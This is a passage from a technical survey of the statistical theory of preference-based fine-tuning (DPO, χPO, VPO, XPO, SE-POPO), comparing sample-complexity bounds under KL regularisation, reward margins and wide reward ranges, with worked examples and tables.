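and clips the resulting reward difference to the range from −2R to 2R, where rewards lie between 0 and R. The extra z corresponds to adding a χ² penalty, which is proportional to the average ratio $C^\pi = \mathbb E_\pi[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$. The log term keeps all probabilities positive, which the derivation of a DPO-style loss requires, but its weight can be as small as one likes.

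Under the KL penalty, the best policy can make an answer up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With the $\chi^2$ penalty, the limit is of order $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

The theorem assumes that the policy class Π contains the best policy under the combined penalty, and that implicit reward differences never exceed V. For a suitable β, the gap in plain reward is then at most of order

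$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^\dagger\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $C^\dagger$ is the average ratio for the comparator. The factor $e^{2R}$ takes the place of κ because the clipping allows differences of up to 2R. If the learner doesn't know $C^\dagger$ and sets β without it, the bound contains $C^\dagger$ instead of its square root.

The proof shows what the stronger penalty achieves. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the implicit reward differences on pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average error under any policy π is at most of order $\sqrt{C^\pi}\,e$. The learned policy also maximises its own implicit reward minus the penalty. If $\hat C$ is its average ratio, then up to constants

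$$J(\pi^\dagger)-J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{C^\dagger}\,e + \beta C^\dagger + \big(\sqrt{\hat C}\,e - \beta\hat C\big).$$

The bracket is at most $e^2/(4\beta)$, however large $\hat C$ is. Setting $\beta = e/\sqrt{C^\dagger}$ makes every term of order $\sqrt{C^\dagger}\,e$. A KL penalty can't cancel the error in this way, since $\hat C$ can be exponentially large in the KL divergence.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and four answers. The reference policy gives answer 0 with probability ½, answers 1 and 2 with probability 1/(2N) each, and answer 3 otherwise. Answer 0 has reward ½, answer 1 has reward 1, and the others have reward 0. The reward class contains one alternative, which swaps the rewards of answers 1 and 2. About 14% of datasets contain neither answer 1 nor answer 2, so both reward functions fit equally well and the learner may pick the wrong one. If it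 does, with N = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO gives answer 2 with probability 96%, and its expected reward is 0.48 lower than that of always giving answer 0. χPO gives answer 0 with probability 99.4%, and its expected reward is only about 0.003 lower. Raising β to about 0.145 reduces DPO's shortfall to 0.03 in this example, but they use a more elaborate construction to rule out every β.

In their summarisation experiment with a one-billion-parameter model, χPO and DPO did about equally well at β = 0.05 after one pass through the data, with win rates of 56.5% and 55.8%. After four passes, the rates were 48% and 38%. At β = 0.005 after one pass, they were 50.6% and 14.7%. The same β means a stronger penalty for χPO than for DPO, so these comparisons somewhat favour χPO, but they do show that it is much less sensitive to the choice of β and the length of training.

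### The supervised loss as pessimism

Liu and colleagues keep the KL penalty and build pessimism into the reward fit. Their theoretical algorithm solves

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+L(r)\Big\},$$

where L(r) is the average logistic loss and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline, such as the distribution of preferred answers in the data. The inner minimum favours rewards that fit the comparisons but give the policy a low value, much as FREEHAND's confidence set does.

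If the maximum and minimum can change places, the policy has the closed form $\pi_r$, and the problem reduces to minimising

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \eta\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[-\log\pi(y|x)].$$

The extra term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, which raises the probability of the baseline answers. In the example with answers a, b and c, it rules out giving c half the time, because the loss falls when that probability moves to a.

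With β = 1/√N, the gap in plain reward is at most of order

$$\frac{\kappa e^R(C_r^2+1)\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\dagger\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sqrt N},$$

where $C_r$ is FREEHAND's coverage coefficient and $\mathcal N$ a covering number of the reward class. FREEHAND's own bound contains $C_r$ instead of its square, and κ instead of $\kappa e^R$, so the simpler algorithm has a weaker guarantee.

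Exchanging the maximum and minimum requires a reward class that is convex or behaves as if it were. Linear rewards qualify, but neural networks of a fixed architecture generally don't. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity the combined loss has no single-policy guarantee, and their four-answer example shows why. The example's two reward functions are mirror images, so the supervised loss is the same for both and can't distinguish them. A convex class would also contain their average, which fits the comparisons equally well and has a lower supervised loss. With N = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the policy for this average reward gives answer 0 with probability 99.8%.

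*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to both offline and online learning. Its method, VPO, adds to the reward's log-loss a multiple of the best policy's value under that reward. A positive multiple makes the fit pessimistic, for offline data, and a negative multiple makes it optimistic, for exploration. In DPO form, the offline version again adds a supervised loss, so the objection about convexity also applies to it. Cen and colleagues prove rates that match those of standard reinforcement learning in both settings.

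In the table, the bounds for DPO and HyPO apply to the regularised objective, while those for χPO and Liu and colleagues' method apply to plain reward. All four bounds omit constants and the dependence on δ.

| Method | Change to the DPO loss | Main assumptions | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | Global coverage | $C_{\text{glo}}\,\kappa\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N}$ |
| HyPO, idealised | KL penalty on fresh samples | Coverage of all policies near the reference | $C_{\text{KL}}\,\kappa\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N}$ |
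| χPO | z + log z instead of log z, with clipping | Coverage of the comparator; implicit reward differences at most V | $Ve^{2R}\sqrt{C^\dagger\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N}$ |
| Liu and colleagues | Adds a supervised loss | Coverage of the comparator; convex-like reward class | $\big(\kappa e^R(C_r^2+1)\sqrt{\log\mathcal N}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\dagger\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)/\sqrt N$ |
| VPO, offline | Adds a supervised loss | Coverage of the comparator; convexity | Same rate as standard offline reinforcement learning |

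## Faster rates from KL regularisation and reward gaps, 2024 to 2026

Most of the bounds so far shrink as 1/√N, so reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. Two groups of results from 2024 onwards improved on this. In the first, the gap is measured in the KL-regularised objective, and only about 1/ε labels are needed. The second requires the best answer to be clearly better than the rest, and then a multiple of log(1/ε) labels is enough.

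### RLHF as a regularised bandit

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gave the first guarantees for a contextual bandit with Bradley–Terry preferences and the KL penalty that developers use in practice. The guarantees hold for linear rewards and cover offline, online and hybrid learning.

Two pessimistic methods have been proposed for offline data. One penalises a policy for uncertainty about its average features, as the pessimistic MLE does. The other lowers each answer's estimated reward according to the uncertainty about that answer, then maximises the regularised objective with the lowered rewards. The second method has a weaker bound, because the average of the individual uncertainties is at least the uncertainty of the average. But it works with ordinary fine-tuning methods, and in DPO it amounts to adding a margin to each comparison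 in the loss.

The online learner compares an answer from its current best policy with one from a second policy. It chooses the second policy to make the comparison as uncertain as possible, while keeping the KL divergence between the two policies below a limit that grows with this uncertainty. After roughly d log d batches and, up to logarithmic factors, $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels in total, at least one of the learner's policies has a regularised gap of order ε. In the hybrid setting, the second answer can come from the reference policy if the offline data cover the difference between the best policy and the reference policy.

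These bounds have the same rate as bounds without a penalty. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best regularised policy for an estimated reward $\hat r$, and $\pi^*_\beta$ the best one for the true reward. The proofs start from the fact that the gap equals

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*_\beta}[r^*-\hat r]-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r^*-\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

Xiong and colleagues bound the first two terms much as one would without regularisation. They keep the last term in their theorems but don't use it to improve the rate.

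### Why the loss is quadratic in the reward error

The derivation of DPO showed that the regularised objective is a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r)$. With the true reward in place of r, this gives

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)\big].$$

The KL divergence between two nearby distributions is roughly quadratic in the distance between them. Suppose a prompt has two answers with equal reference probabilities and a true reward difference of 1, and β = 1. Overestimating the difference by 0.2 gives a loss of 0.0037, while overestimating it by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.00095, about a quarter as much. So if the reward error shrinks as 1/√N, the loss shrinks as 1/N. Without the KL penalty, the learner picks the answer with the highest estimated reward, so an error either changes nothing or loses the full reward difference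 between two answers.

An exact formula holds for any number of answers. Let $\pi_t$ be the best regularised policy for the reward $(1-t)\hat r+t\,r^*$, so that $\pi_t$ moves from $\hat\pi$ to $\pi^*_\beta$ as t goes from 0 to 1. For each prompt,

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)=\frac1\beta\int_0^1(1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(\hat r-r^*)\,dt.$$

This formula is a second-order Taylor expansion of log Z, where Z is the normalising constant. The second derivative of log Z along the path is the variance divided by β². If every reward is off by at most e, the gap is at most $e^2/(2\beta)$. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved a bound of this kind with a constant twice as large in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, and used it to obtain the first 1/ε rate for this problem. The formula suits preference data because adding a constant to the reward of every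 answer doesn't change the variance.

However, the variance is taken under the policies $\pi_t$, while the labels control the error only on the data. The results below differ mainly in how they relate this variance to the error on the data.

### Two rounds of labels, and logarithmic regret

The method of Zhao and colleagues (2024) collects labels in two rounds. The first round compares answers from the reference policy, enough of them to estimate every answer's reward to within β. The regularised policy for these estimates then gives each answer a probability within a constant factor of what any $\pi_t$ gives it. This policy generates the answers for the second round, and the final reward model uses both rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1, the two rounds need on the order of

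$$\frac{D^2\log\mathcal N}{\beta^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\log\mathcal N}{\beta\,\varepsilon}$$

labels. Here $\mathcal N$ is the covering number of the reward class, and D² compares the largest squared error on a single answer with the mean squared error under the reference policy. D² is a form of all-policy coverage, since it involves every answer. There are separate theorems for numerical ratings and for preferences. If rewards can be as large as B, the first has a factor of B² and the second a factor of $e^B$.

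Coverage affects only the first round, where the number of labels needed doesn't grow as ε shrinks. The first round can still need more labels than the second. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the first needs 10,000 labels and the second 1,000, ignoring constants and log $\mathcal N$. For the same D² and β, the second round needs more only when ε is below 0.001.

The paper also proves a lower bound, for both kinds of feedback, of order

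$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon},\,\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\Big\}\log\mathcal N.$$

The fast rate therefore applies only when ε is smaller than β. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the two terms are 1,000 and 10,000, so regularisation can save a factor of ten. For β = 0.001, they are 100,000 and 10,000, and the problem is as hard as without a penalty. (The theorem itself assumes ε < 1/256, so these numbers only show how the terms compare.)

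*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removed the coverage assumption for online learners that observe numerical rewards. In each round, the learner fits a reward function, adds a margin b for uncertainty and samples an answer from the regularised policy for this optimistic reward. With high probability, the optimistic reward is at least as high as the true reward for every answer. Moving along the path from the optimistic reward to the true one then lowers the rewards of overestimated answers the most, which shifts probability away from them. The mean squared error is therefore largest at the start of the path, under the policy that the learner runs. Since the optimistic reward is at most 2b too high, the gap is at most 2/β times the average of b² under that policy.

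The proof here adds up the squares of the margins. By the elliptical potential bound, this sum grows only logarithmically in T, so the regret is of order $E\log(\mathcal N T)/\beta$, where E is the eluder dimension of the reward class. Regret proofs like that of Pacchiano and colleagues add up the margins themselves, which gives √T. A version for tasks with H steps also has logarithmic regret, with an extra factor of H². Its proof replaces the learned policy with the optimal policy one step at a time. Zhao and colleagues (2025) remark that their results extend to preferences but don't prove it.

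### Greedy and pessimistic learners

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues show that a learner with preference data can achieve the fast rate without assuming a margin. Offline, the learner fits a reward model by maximum likelihood and uses the optimal KL-regularised policy for that reward, as developers do. Online, it repeats both steps after every label, and each label compares an answer from its current policy with one from the reference policy.

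The explanation is that the penalty already forces some exploration. With rewards between 0 and 1, it keeps every probability within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference policy's, so data that cover the reference policy also cover every $\pi_t$ up to that factor. The online regret is of order $e^{1/\beta}E\log(\mathcal N T)$, where E is the eluder dimension for reward differences. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes the dependence on the eluder dimension for KL-regularised contextual bandits. The offline result needs

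$$\frac{6\,e^{1+2/\beta}\,C\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{\beta\,\varepsilon}$$

labels, where C is the largest ratio between how often the reference policy and the data produce a pair of answers. Leaving out C and the logarithm, ε = 0.01 requires about 12,000 labels for β = 1 but about 8 trillion for β = 0.1. In simulations with six actions, greedy learners had only slightly higher regret than optimistic ones. But these used β = 1, where the exponential factor in the online bound is just 2.7.

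Part of the exponential dependence on 1/β is unavoidable for the greedy learner, as a variant of Huang and colleagues' four-answer example shows. The reference policy gives a safe answer with probability ½, a rare answer with probability 1/10,000, and a third answer the rest of the time. The safe answer has reward ½, and the other two have reward 0. The class contains one other reward function, which gives the rare answer a reward of 1. A dataset of 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance of missing the rare answer. If the greedy learner then picks the wrong function and β = 0.05, it gives the rare answer with probability 81%, and its regularised gap is about 0.73. In examples of this type, the number of labels that the greedy learner needs grows as $e^{1/(2\beta)}$. A pessimistic learner would use the lower of the two rewards for the rare answer and have no gap.

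*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that pessimism gives the 1/ε rate under single-policy coverage. The integral formula shows why. If the estimated reward is nowhere above the true one, moving along the path shifts probability towards the underestimated answers, so the mean squared error is largest at the end of the path, under $\pi^*_\beta$. Hence

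$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac1{2\beta}\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*_\beta}\big[(r^*-\hat r)^2\big],$$

which depends on 1/β only linearly. The same inequality also improves the second offline method of Xiong and colleagues, whose lowered rewards are underestimates up to a constant. Its gap becomes at most of order $\kappa^2 d/\beta$ times the mean squared uncertainty of the answers that $\pi^*_\beta$ gives. With a fixed level of coverage, this shrinks as 1/N. However, coverage itself can depend exponentially on 1/β, through the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$.

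Wu and colleagues also call their coverage condition single-policy, because the data have to cover only the reference policy. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, class it as all-policy coverage. The all-policy label fits the proof better, because the proof relies on the data covering every candidate policy up to the exponential factor.

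### Forward KL and longer horizons

The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is called the reverse KL. The forward KL swaps the two policies and mainly penalises a policy for dropping answers that the reference policy gives. For each prompt, the best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two answers have rewards 1 and 0 and equal reference probabilities, and β = 0.1. The best policy gives the worse answer 4.8% of the time under the forward penalty and 0.0045% under the reverse one.

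Proofs for other penalties rely on strong convexity, which the forward KL lacks. The best earlier upper bound for offline comparisons was of order 1/ε². Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a 1/ε rate, but for observed numerical rewards rather than comparisons. Their algorithm subtracts an uncertainty margin from each estimated reward and finds the best policy for the lowered rewards. With S prompts and A answers, it needs about $C^2SA/(\beta\varepsilon)$ samples, where C is the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. The lower bound is of order $SA/(\beta\varepsilon)$ when the penalty is strong enough, so the rate in ε is optimal but the dependence on C may not be. As with the reverse KL, the 1/ε² rate returns when the penalty is very weak.

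*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) extends the 1/ε rate to Q-learning in tabular tasks with H steps, also assuming observed rewards. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action and updates the estimate after every recorded transition. The regularised version replaces the value of the best next action with a soft maximum, $\beta\log\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}]$. The data need not come from the reference policy, but they must cover the state-action pairs that the optimal regularised policy visits.

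Without pessimism, the sample bound contains a factor of $e^{(H+1)/\beta}$ when rewards are scaled so that a trajectory earns at most 1. For H = 5 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 10²⁶. Pessimism isn't necessary for the 1/ε rate, but it removes this factor, which is very large when the KL penalty is weak.

The table gives the number of samples needed for a regularised gap of ε when total rewards are at most 1, leaving out constants and most logarithms.

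| Work | Feedback | Coverage | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, online | Preferences | None needed | $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Zhao and colleagues (2024), two rounds | Ratings or preferences | All answers | $\big(D^2/\beta^2+1/(\beta\varepsilon)\big)\log\mathcal N$ |
| Zhao and colleagues (2025), online | Observed rewards | None needed | $E\log\mathcal N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |
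| Wu and colleagues, offline | Preferences | Reference policy | $e^{2/\beta}\,C\log\mathcal N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |
| Zhao and colleagues (2026), forward KL, tabular | Observed rewards | Regularised optimum | $C^2SA/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |
| Hao and colleagues, with pessimism | Observed rewards | Regularised optimum | $H^5SAC/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |

### When the best answer has a margin

Even faster rates are possible if the reward of the best answer to every prompt exceeds that of every other answer by a margin of at least some Δ > 0, as AURORA's query bound assumes. Reward errors below Δ/2 can't change which answer ranks first, so the learner only needs to estimate rewards to a fixed accuracy, however small ε is. The probability of a larger error falls exponentially with the number of labels, and so does the expected loss.

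Chen and Tan (2024) propose RL-LOW, an algorithm for offline preferences and linear rewards, in *Order-Optimal Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Preference Feedback*. Its simple regret, which counts only the final choice, falls exponentially with the number of labels, at a rate that depends on the reward gaps between the best action and the others. Their lower bound has the same exponent up to a constant factor, so no algorithm can do much better on problems with the same gaps.

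*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) applies the idea to the greedy learners that Wu and colleagues study. Kang measures "temperature-zero regret", the reward lost by always giving the answer that the learned reward ranks first. This is the relevant quantity if, for example, developers use a reward model to pick the best of several candidate answers. Regularised regret instead measures how well the learner recovers a whole randomised policy, including the probabilities of inferior answers.

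The theorem assumes that the reward class is compact and that every function in it has a margin of at least Δ. An offline learner with comparisons from the reference policy then needs only O(log(1/ε)) labels to reach an expected loss of ε. An online learner's total loss over all rounds stays below a constant, but this total excludes the loss from the answers it samples to collect feedback, which remain random.

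The proof first shows that the loss is either zero or at least some fixed positive amount. Reward functions that differ by less than Δ/2 everywhere agree on every best answer, so by compactness there are only finitely many rules for choosing answers. Each wrong rule fits the preferences worse than the truth by at least a fixed γ, and a concentration bound shows that it is exponentially unlikely that this difference fails to appear in the data.

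The constant can be very large. For example, suppose two answers have equal reference probabilities and the class contains just two reward functions, one giving the first answer a reward 0.2 higher and the other giving the second a reward 0.2 higher. Then γ is about 0.01, and the theorem requires about 4.5 million comparisons for an expected loss of 0.01. The MLE here chooses the answer that wins more often, which needs about 540 comparisons for the same loss.

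Requiring a margin for every function in the class is also much stronger than requiring one for the true reward. If two reward functions in the class have different best answers for some prompt, and a continuous path within the class connects them, then some function on the path has a tie for the best answer. The class of all linear rewards with parameters in a ball therefore violates the condition, except in trivial cases. Even a margin for the true reward alone is demanding, since a language model can word the same answer in two almost equally good ways.

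Kang's simulation used a randomly drawn problem with six actions and a reward gap of at least 0.2 on all 20,000 contexts. Such problems are rare, and the first to qualify was the 47th drawn. On that problem, the total temperature-zero regret levelled off after about 100 of 200 rounds. In the offline version, an exponential curve fitted the average loss better than a curve proportional to 1/N. Kang points out that the fitted class included a reward function that gives every action the same reward, so the experiment goes beyond what the theorem covers.

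### Three objectives for the same data

None of these results contradicts the lower bound of order 1/√N for linear rewards. That bound concerns plain reward, and the hard problems used to prove it have reward differences that shrink as N grows, which a fixed margin rules out. As an illustration, the table gives the approximate number of random pairs that the MLE needs in the worst case for a single problem with two equally likely answers. Half of all random pairs compare an answer with itself and provide no information.

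| What the learner has to achieve | Expected loss 0.01 | Expected loss 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer, whatever the reward difference | 2,300 | 230,000 |
| Match the regularised optimum, β = 0.1 | 730 | 9,700 |
| Pick the better answer when the difference is at least 0.2 | 540 | 1,300 |

Reducing the loss by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many pairs in the first row, about 13 times as many in the second and 2.4 times as many in the third. All three cases use the same kind of label.

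The fast rate for the regularised objective doesn't carry over to plain reward, because the bound on the plain gap has the extra term $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\dagger\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Suppose the reference policy gives the best answer 10% of the time and $\pi^\dagger$ always gives it, so the KL divergence is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. To guarantee a plain gap of 0.01, one could keep the regularised gap and the KL term to 0.005 each. This requires $\beta \approx 0.0022$, and the fast rate $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ with $\varepsilon = 0.005$ then gives about 92,000 labels, compared with 10,000 from applying the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate directly to the plain gap with $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

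## The exponential cost of a wide reward range, 2024 to 2026

Many of the fast rates assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, as *When Greedy Sampling Explores* does, which keeps κ at 5.1 or less. But on a question with a single correct answer, judges nearly always prefer the correct answer to a wrong one, which implies a large reward difference under the Bradley–Terry model. If rewards range up to R, Zhan and colleagues' bound for linear rewards requires a number of labels proportional to $e^{2R}$. Several papers since 2024 study whether a better algorithm could avoid this exponential growth.

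### Where the factor enters

The exponential factor is κ, which enters when a proof converts errors in preference probabilities into errors in reward differences. The conversion multiplies errors by only a small factor when the two answers are similar in quality, because the sigmoid is steep there. But most proofs use the smallest slope over the whole reward range, because they don't restrict which answers the judge compares. Whether the exponential factor actually applies therefore depends on the opponent, meaning the second answer in each comparison.

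### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, add exploration to DPO with one extra term. Each round of their algorithm, XPO, has two steps:

1. Draw one answer from the current policy and another, $\tilde y_t$, from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and ask for a label.
2. Choose the next policy by minimising the total DPO loss on all the labels so far plus $\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i|x_i)$.

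The extra term favours policies that assign lower probability to the reference answers. Under DPO's formula, the best regularised value for a prompt equals $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ for every answer y, so a lower probability for the reference answers corresponds to a higher estimated value. This makes the learner optimistic.

After T rounds, the best of XPO's policies has a regularised gap of at most order

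$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{T}}$$

up to logarithms, where V limits the size of the implicit rewards. The coverability coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best possible data distribution could cover every policy in the class. With two answers it is at most 2, even if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ almost never gives the better one. By contrast, Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO, which draws both answers from its current policy and has no extra term, can keep a gap of at least 1/8 for $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, or about 134,000 for β = 0.01. The guarantee for XPO also covers tasks with many steps, provided the transitions are deterministic.

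The bound does not depend exponentially on 1/β, but the number of labels grows as $e^{4R}$. (A factor of $e^R$ instead of $e^{2R}$ is enough to convert probabilities into rewards, which would reduce the growth to $e^{2R}$.) Xie and colleagues call the exponential dependence on R an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model and point out that all earlier guarantees have it. Later work treated this as a conjecture that the exponential factor might be unavoidable.

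### Opponents that always lose

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that this exponential dependence does occur for learners that always draw the opponent from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its example has three answers with rewards 0, R and R − 2. The reference policy nearly always gives the first answer, and gives each of the others with probability 1/M. The other two beat the first almost every time, and until one of them loses, the learner can't tell from the labels which is better. With probability at least 1/64, the learner's regularised gap stays above 0.01 for $\min\{M, e^R/2\}$ rounds, whatever the size of its exploration bonus. For R = 10 and a large M, that is about 11,000 rounds. If β is small, the gap is close to 1, because the learner splits its answers evenly between two whose rewards differ by 2.

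Online VPO draws both answers from the current policy, which can fail in a different way. In one example, one answer has reward 1 and two have reward 0, and VPO measures its optimism relative to a policy that mostly gives the best answer. If the learner misses the best answer at first, it keeps comparing the other two. With probability at least 0.16, this continues for $e^{R/\beta}/2$ rounds, where R is the largest reward that the class allows. The true rewards differ by only 1, so the exponential number of rounds comes from poor exploration, not from the flat part of the sigmoid.

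### SE-POPO

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, remove the exponential factor for single-step problems by improving the opponent in stages. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works as follows:

1. Start with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the opponent.
2. For T rounds, draw one answer from the current policy and one from the opponent, and ask for a label. Choose the next policy by maximising the log-likelihood of the labels under its implicit reward, plus α times its predicted win rate against the opponent.
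3. Pick one of the T policies at random and make it the new opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ⌈R⌉ stages in total, and return the last policy picked.

The bonus in step 2 rewards a high predicted win rate instead of a high predicted reward. The proof can therefore bound the shortfall in win rate relative to the best policy without any conversion. Over one stage, the total shortfall is of order $\sqrt{dT\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}$ up to logarithms, where $\mathcal G$ is the reward class and the preference probabilities are linear in d features. (The published value of α is roughly the reciprocal of the one that the proof needs.)

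Even a very bad opponent is useful at first. If the reward of its answer is 10 below that of the best answer, the best answer beats it 99.995% of the time, while an answer at most 1 better than the opponent's wins at most 73% of the time. A policy whose average win rate is within one percentage point of the best policy's therefore gives these weaker answers less than 4% of the time. The rest of its answers are more than 1 better than the opponent's. After about R stages, the opponent is within 1 of the best answer on nearly all prompts.

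The last stage can then convert win rates into rewards cheaply. If y is at most 1 better than the opponent's answer y′, y\* is the best answer and P is the true preference probability, then

$$r^*(y^*)-r^*(y)\;\le\;20R\,\big[P(y^*\succ y')-P(y\succ y')\big].$$

With a small enough β and a bounded KL divergence between the best policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, SE-POPO reaches a gap of ε in plain reward with

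$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{d\,R^7\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)$$

labels. Constants aside, $R^7$ is 10 million for R = 10, compared with 485 million for κ². For R = 5 it is about 78,000, which is worse than κ² at 23,000. A small change to the proof reduces the power to five. During the early stages, the proof uses the 20R inequality to show that a policy more than 1 below the best must improve on its opponent. But if it fails to improve by more than 1, its win rate falls short of the best answer's by at least 0.15, whatever R is, so that step needs no factor of R. $R^5$ is below κ² for every R ≥ 1.

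However, d could itself be exponential in the reward range. With one prompt and A answers, d is at most A², so the improvement is real in that case. But if the reward is linear in some features, the preference probabilities generally aren't, and the usual bound on their eluder dimension contains κ². An extension of SE-POPO to general classes uses a related measure, so it doesn't rule out exponential dependence on the reward range for linear rewards.

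Li and Yan update the opponent in every round, comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Without a KL penalty, and for A answers to a single prompt, their regret is of order $(A^{3/2}R^{3/2}+A^2R)\sqrt T$. This converts into about $(A^3R^3+A^4R^2)/\varepsilon^2$ labels, which is at most cubic in R. With a penalty, the regret grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is faster than $\sqrt T$ and so means slower learning. They conjecture that, with a penalty, removing the exponential factors always requires slower learning.

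### What the experiments test

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for three iterations, using a reward model as the judge. On new prompts of the same kind, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. Its lead was larger on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, where the length-adjusted scores were 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1, but the researchers had also used AlpacaEval to choose the size of the exploration bonuses. In this practical version, all three methods drew both answers from the latest policy, so the comparison tests SE-POPO's bonus but not its staged opponents.

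A separate experiment with DPO tests the choice of opponent more directly. After three iterations, drawing both answers from the latest policy gave a win rate of 91.2% against the original model, compared with 89.4% when the second answer always came from the original model. The average rewards differed much more, at −0.02 and −2.63. (The paper's table swaps these two rewards, contradicting its text and main results.) The larger gap in rewards fits the theory, because a win rate against a weak opponent can barely rise once it is near 90%, even if the answers keep improving.

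### Is the factor fundamental?

Jia and colleagues' 2025 theorems for preferences contain the factor $Re^{2R}$, where $R$ is the largest total reward of a trajectory. They wrote that this exponential dependence is a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley–Terry model and not an artefact of their analysis. To support this, they cite other upper bounds with the same exponential dependence, but those bounds don't prove that it is necessary.

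SE-POPO doesn't contradict those theorems, which concern fixed datasets. One of them also bounds a different quantity, the error in the estimated reward difference between trajectories from any two policies. Keeping that error small can require exponentially many labels in the reward range, because measuring a difference of 10 between two answers can take millions of labels. But a few labels are enough to show which answer is better, and SE-POPO never has to estimate how much better its policy is than the reference.

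When outcomes are random, though, even an online learner may need to estimate the size of a large reward difference. In the three-outcome example of Wang, Liu and Jin, action a leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal probability, and action b always leads to the middle one. If the rewards are close to R, R/2 and 0, every informative comparison involves a difference of about R/2 or more. For R = 20, estimating the difference in value between a and b with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2.2 million labels, however the learner chooses its comparisons. So the exponential factor is unavoidable in general for tasks with random transitions. SE-POPO avoids it because in a single-step problem the best answer to a prompt is also the one that wins most often.

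### Fixed datasets

An offline learner can't replace a low-reward answer in a comparison with a better one, so the number of labels it needs depends on which pairs the dataset contains. Suppose answers a and b both have rewards close to 10, answer c has reward 0, and the learner must determine whether a or b is better. The table gives the approximate number of labels needed to estimate the difference in reward between a and b with a standard error of 0.1.

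| Pairs in the dataset | Labels |
|---|---|
| Always a against b | 400 |
| Both answers drawn from a policy that gives a and b 10% of the time each | 20,000 |
| Both answers drawn from a policy that gives a and b 1% of the time each | 2 million |
| Always a or b, equally often, against c | 8.8 million |

The last row leads to a lower bound. If a and b differ by ε, no algorithm can reliably identify the better one with fewer than about κ/ε² labels of this kind, so the gap is at least of order $\sqrt{\kappa/N}$. FREEHAND's coverage coefficient is at most √2 in this example, so good coverage in that sense doesn't remove the exponential dependence on the reward range. FREEHAND's upper bound is of order $\kappa/\sqrt N$, which is larger than the lower bound by a factor of √κ.

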